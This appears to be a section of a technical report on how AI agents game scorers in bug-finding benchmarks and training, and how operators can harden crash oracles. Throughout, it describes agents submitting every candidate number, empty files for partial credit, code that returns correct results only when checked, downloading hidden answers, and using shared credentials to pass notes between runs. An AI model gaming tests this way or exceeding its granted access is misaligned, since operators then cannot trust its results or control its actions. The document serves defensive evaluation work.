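When attackers had full knowledge of the grading code, more than three-quarters of the attacks that passed SplitBench succeeded because the tests were weak. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file, so the attacker passed by submitting every number below ten million.

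The equivalent in bug finding is a crash oracle that accepts the wrong crash. Rebuilding the target doesn't help, because the clean copy still has all of its developers' bugs. An agent can submit the easiest crash it knows, and a loose rule will accept it. The agent can't put every possible answer in one file, though, because AddressSanitizer stops the target at the first error. If the rule compares the crash's type and location, as Xiaomi does, the wrong crashes that still get through are mainly from other bugs in the same function.

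Agents can also game partial credit. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain. An early version gave 0.3 points to any exploit that compiled, and agents collected the points by submitting empty contracts. The current version gives credit only if the exploit extracts measurable value.

The operator of a bug finder might want to give similar credit for reaching the right function, since a hard task otherwise provides no training signal. But the image parser's harness calls `parse_image` on every input, so even an empty file would earn the credit. If 4 of 16 attempts submit an empty file for 0.3 points and the others earn nothing, the average is 0.075 and each empty file gets an advantage of +0.225, which trains the model to submit empty files.

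A rule can also be too strict. CyberChainBench at first gave agents no credit when they described the right flaw under a different name. It now treats equivalent names as the same. Sanitizer reports can vary in what they call the same flaw. If an overflow lands in memory the program has already freed, AddressSanitizer reports a use after free instead of a buffer overflow.

Zeng's results show that careless tightening can make a scorer reject honest work. When repairs were made without checking that honest solutions still passed, Opus 5's success rate on attacks with the scorer's code fell to 57.5%, slightly lower than the 63.1% with those checks. But its success rate on honest work fell to 71.2%, compared with 91.2% with the checks. The operator should therefore replay a collection of known-valid PoCs after every change to a crash oracle.

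An operator can also search for loose scoring rules by making the task impossible. The agent gets the usual bug description, but the operator builds both the workspace and the scorer from source code in which the developers have already fixed the bug. Any reward then points to a crash the rule should have rejected, a forged report or an incomplete patch. Houlamy and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark that uses the same idea. Its tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

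### Failures that count as success

A scorer fails open when it treats its own failure as a pass. Shao and colleagues found a simple example in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long agent tasks, where a grader error gave full credit to an empty submission.

In bug finding, the risk is greatest when the scoring rule also uses a patched build. If a run on the vulnerable build times out and the scorer records "no crash", the agent gets no reward, but on the patched build "no crash" is the result the agent needs. Suppose a JavaScript PoC triggers an unrelated bug that exists in both builds. If the script can recognise the patched build and loop forever there, the run times out without a sanitizer report, and a scorer that checks only for a report will accept the PoC.

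Agents have used similar tricks. In a set of tasks on speeding up GPU programs, Zeng's attacker submitted code that returned correct results when the scorer checked them and zeros when it measured speed.

Even a normal exit can be misleading. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to repair a crashing program, and Houlamy's attacker passed by making the program exit before it reached the faulty code. A JavaScript PoC could do the same on a patched engine if the operator hadn't removed the `quit` command.

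The patched build should therefore count as free of the bug only if the target finishes without a sanitizer report, a timeout or a forced stop. If the target hangs on the patched build, it is safer in training to give no reward, although this will occasionally reject a valid PoC.

SEC-bench Pro is more lenient because it counts an "unsure" verdict as a success. This avoids penalizing an agent for the operator's faults, and may do little harm in a benchmark whose results people also review. In training, however, an agent could learn to cause the failures that lead to this verdict.

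### PoCs the agent remembered or looked up

A copied PoC crashes the clean target just as reliably as one the agent worked out itself. The scorer can't distinguish them because their bytes may be identical.

Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in a Terminal-Bench 3 task with a separate scorer. Agents had to find which records in a telecom company's data referred to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that matched the records it had been given. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both received the full reward of 1.00.

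Such shortcuts can make many of a benchmark's scores misleading. In Frontier Science, a set of research questions, Shao and colleagues judged that 331 of 494 successful runs had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had copied from the paper behind the question. In a subset they labelled by hand, answers that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 points and the others 0.403. Most other benchmarks they audited had much lower rates, even though for several of them the team checked only runs that already seemed suspicious.

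Benchmarks built from old software bugs carry a similar risk, since the bug reports, the patches and sometimes the PoCs are public. *Antiproof* (2026) presents a system that writes PoCs to confirm vulnerabilities. Its agent is instructed not to use reference PoCs or search the web, but enforcing that rule requires removing the PoC files and cutting off internet access.

Neither measure helps if the model saw the PoC or a detailed description of it during training. If the model remembers the bug well enough to succeed on every attempt, a filter like Xiaomi's removes that group of attempts. But if recall works in only some attempts, the update favours those, and the model learns to rely on its memory.

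Monitoring can catch some lookups. BenchShield records what happens during a run and has several language models review the evidence. It reached a verdict on 87.5% of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were right. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, or $5,000 to $10,000 for a training step with 1,000 attempts, so an operator would probably check only a sample.

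An agent that recalls a published bug from memory leaves no download or file access to detect, and Shao and colleagues treat such recall as outside the scope of their detector. The best protection for an evaluation is to use unpublished bugs, for example by having agents search the latest version of a project.

### Services that connect separate attempts

Training of this kind compares 16 attempts at a task as if they were independent. A service that every attempt can write to breaks that assumption. According to Houlamy and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident, agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations were allowed to use a package mirror. The agents used its shared credentials to build a message board and pass notes between runs.

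A bug-finding agent could post a working PoC on such a board. Suppose one attempt at the image parser finds the 205-byte file and seven others copy it from the board. Eight of the group's 16 attempts then succeed, and each of the eight gets an advantage of +0.5, including the seven that only copied. In a benchmark, the same copying would raise the success rate from about 6% to 50%.

Running every submission on a clean target doesn't prevent copying, because the copied file is valid. Rejecting duplicates would catch only exact copies, and it could penalise honest agents that arrive at the same short file. Giving each attempt a new workspace doesn't help either if the shared service keeps its data.

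SplitBench closes one such route by passing on only ordinary requests to the language model. The agent can't use the provider's file storage to leave notes, and it never receives the account's access key. But SplitBench doesn't control what an agent does on a website it is allowed to visit, and Houlamy and colleagues list this as outside the framework's scope.

Bug-finding attempts may share a package mirror, a compiler cache and the server that accepts PoCs. The operator can install all packages before the agent starts, or provide a mirror that agents can't upload to. Each attempt needs its own compiler cache, and the PoC server should never return files or output from another attempt.

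An agent that escapes its sandbox can get around all these controls, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes this a practical concern.

### What a submission-only interface would change

A submission-only interface leaves most of these routes open. The target still has unrelated bugs, the operator needs a rule for accepting crashes, and a patched build can fail in a way that the scorer wrongly counts as a pass. The model can also reproduce a memorized PoC.

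An agent needs network access to look one up, whether or not it has a built target. The original CyberGym let agents download files during a task. The Inspect Evals port keeps the same basic interface but blocks internet access.

The interface does reduce the number of services that attempts have to share. An agent that never compiles the target needs no package mirror or compiler cache, only the PoC server and the connection to the language model. An operator can nearly match this in a free workspace by installing everything in advance.

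Access to a build makes the clearest difference when an agent attacks the scorer through the target. With a debugger and a build identical to the scorer's, the agent can practise taking over the process until the attack works, then submit the finished file. Without a build, it has to develop the attack from the source code and the scorer's replies, which is much harder. None of the three teams measured this difference, and it shrinks if the agent can compile the target from the supplied source, as some of CyberGym's agents tried to do.
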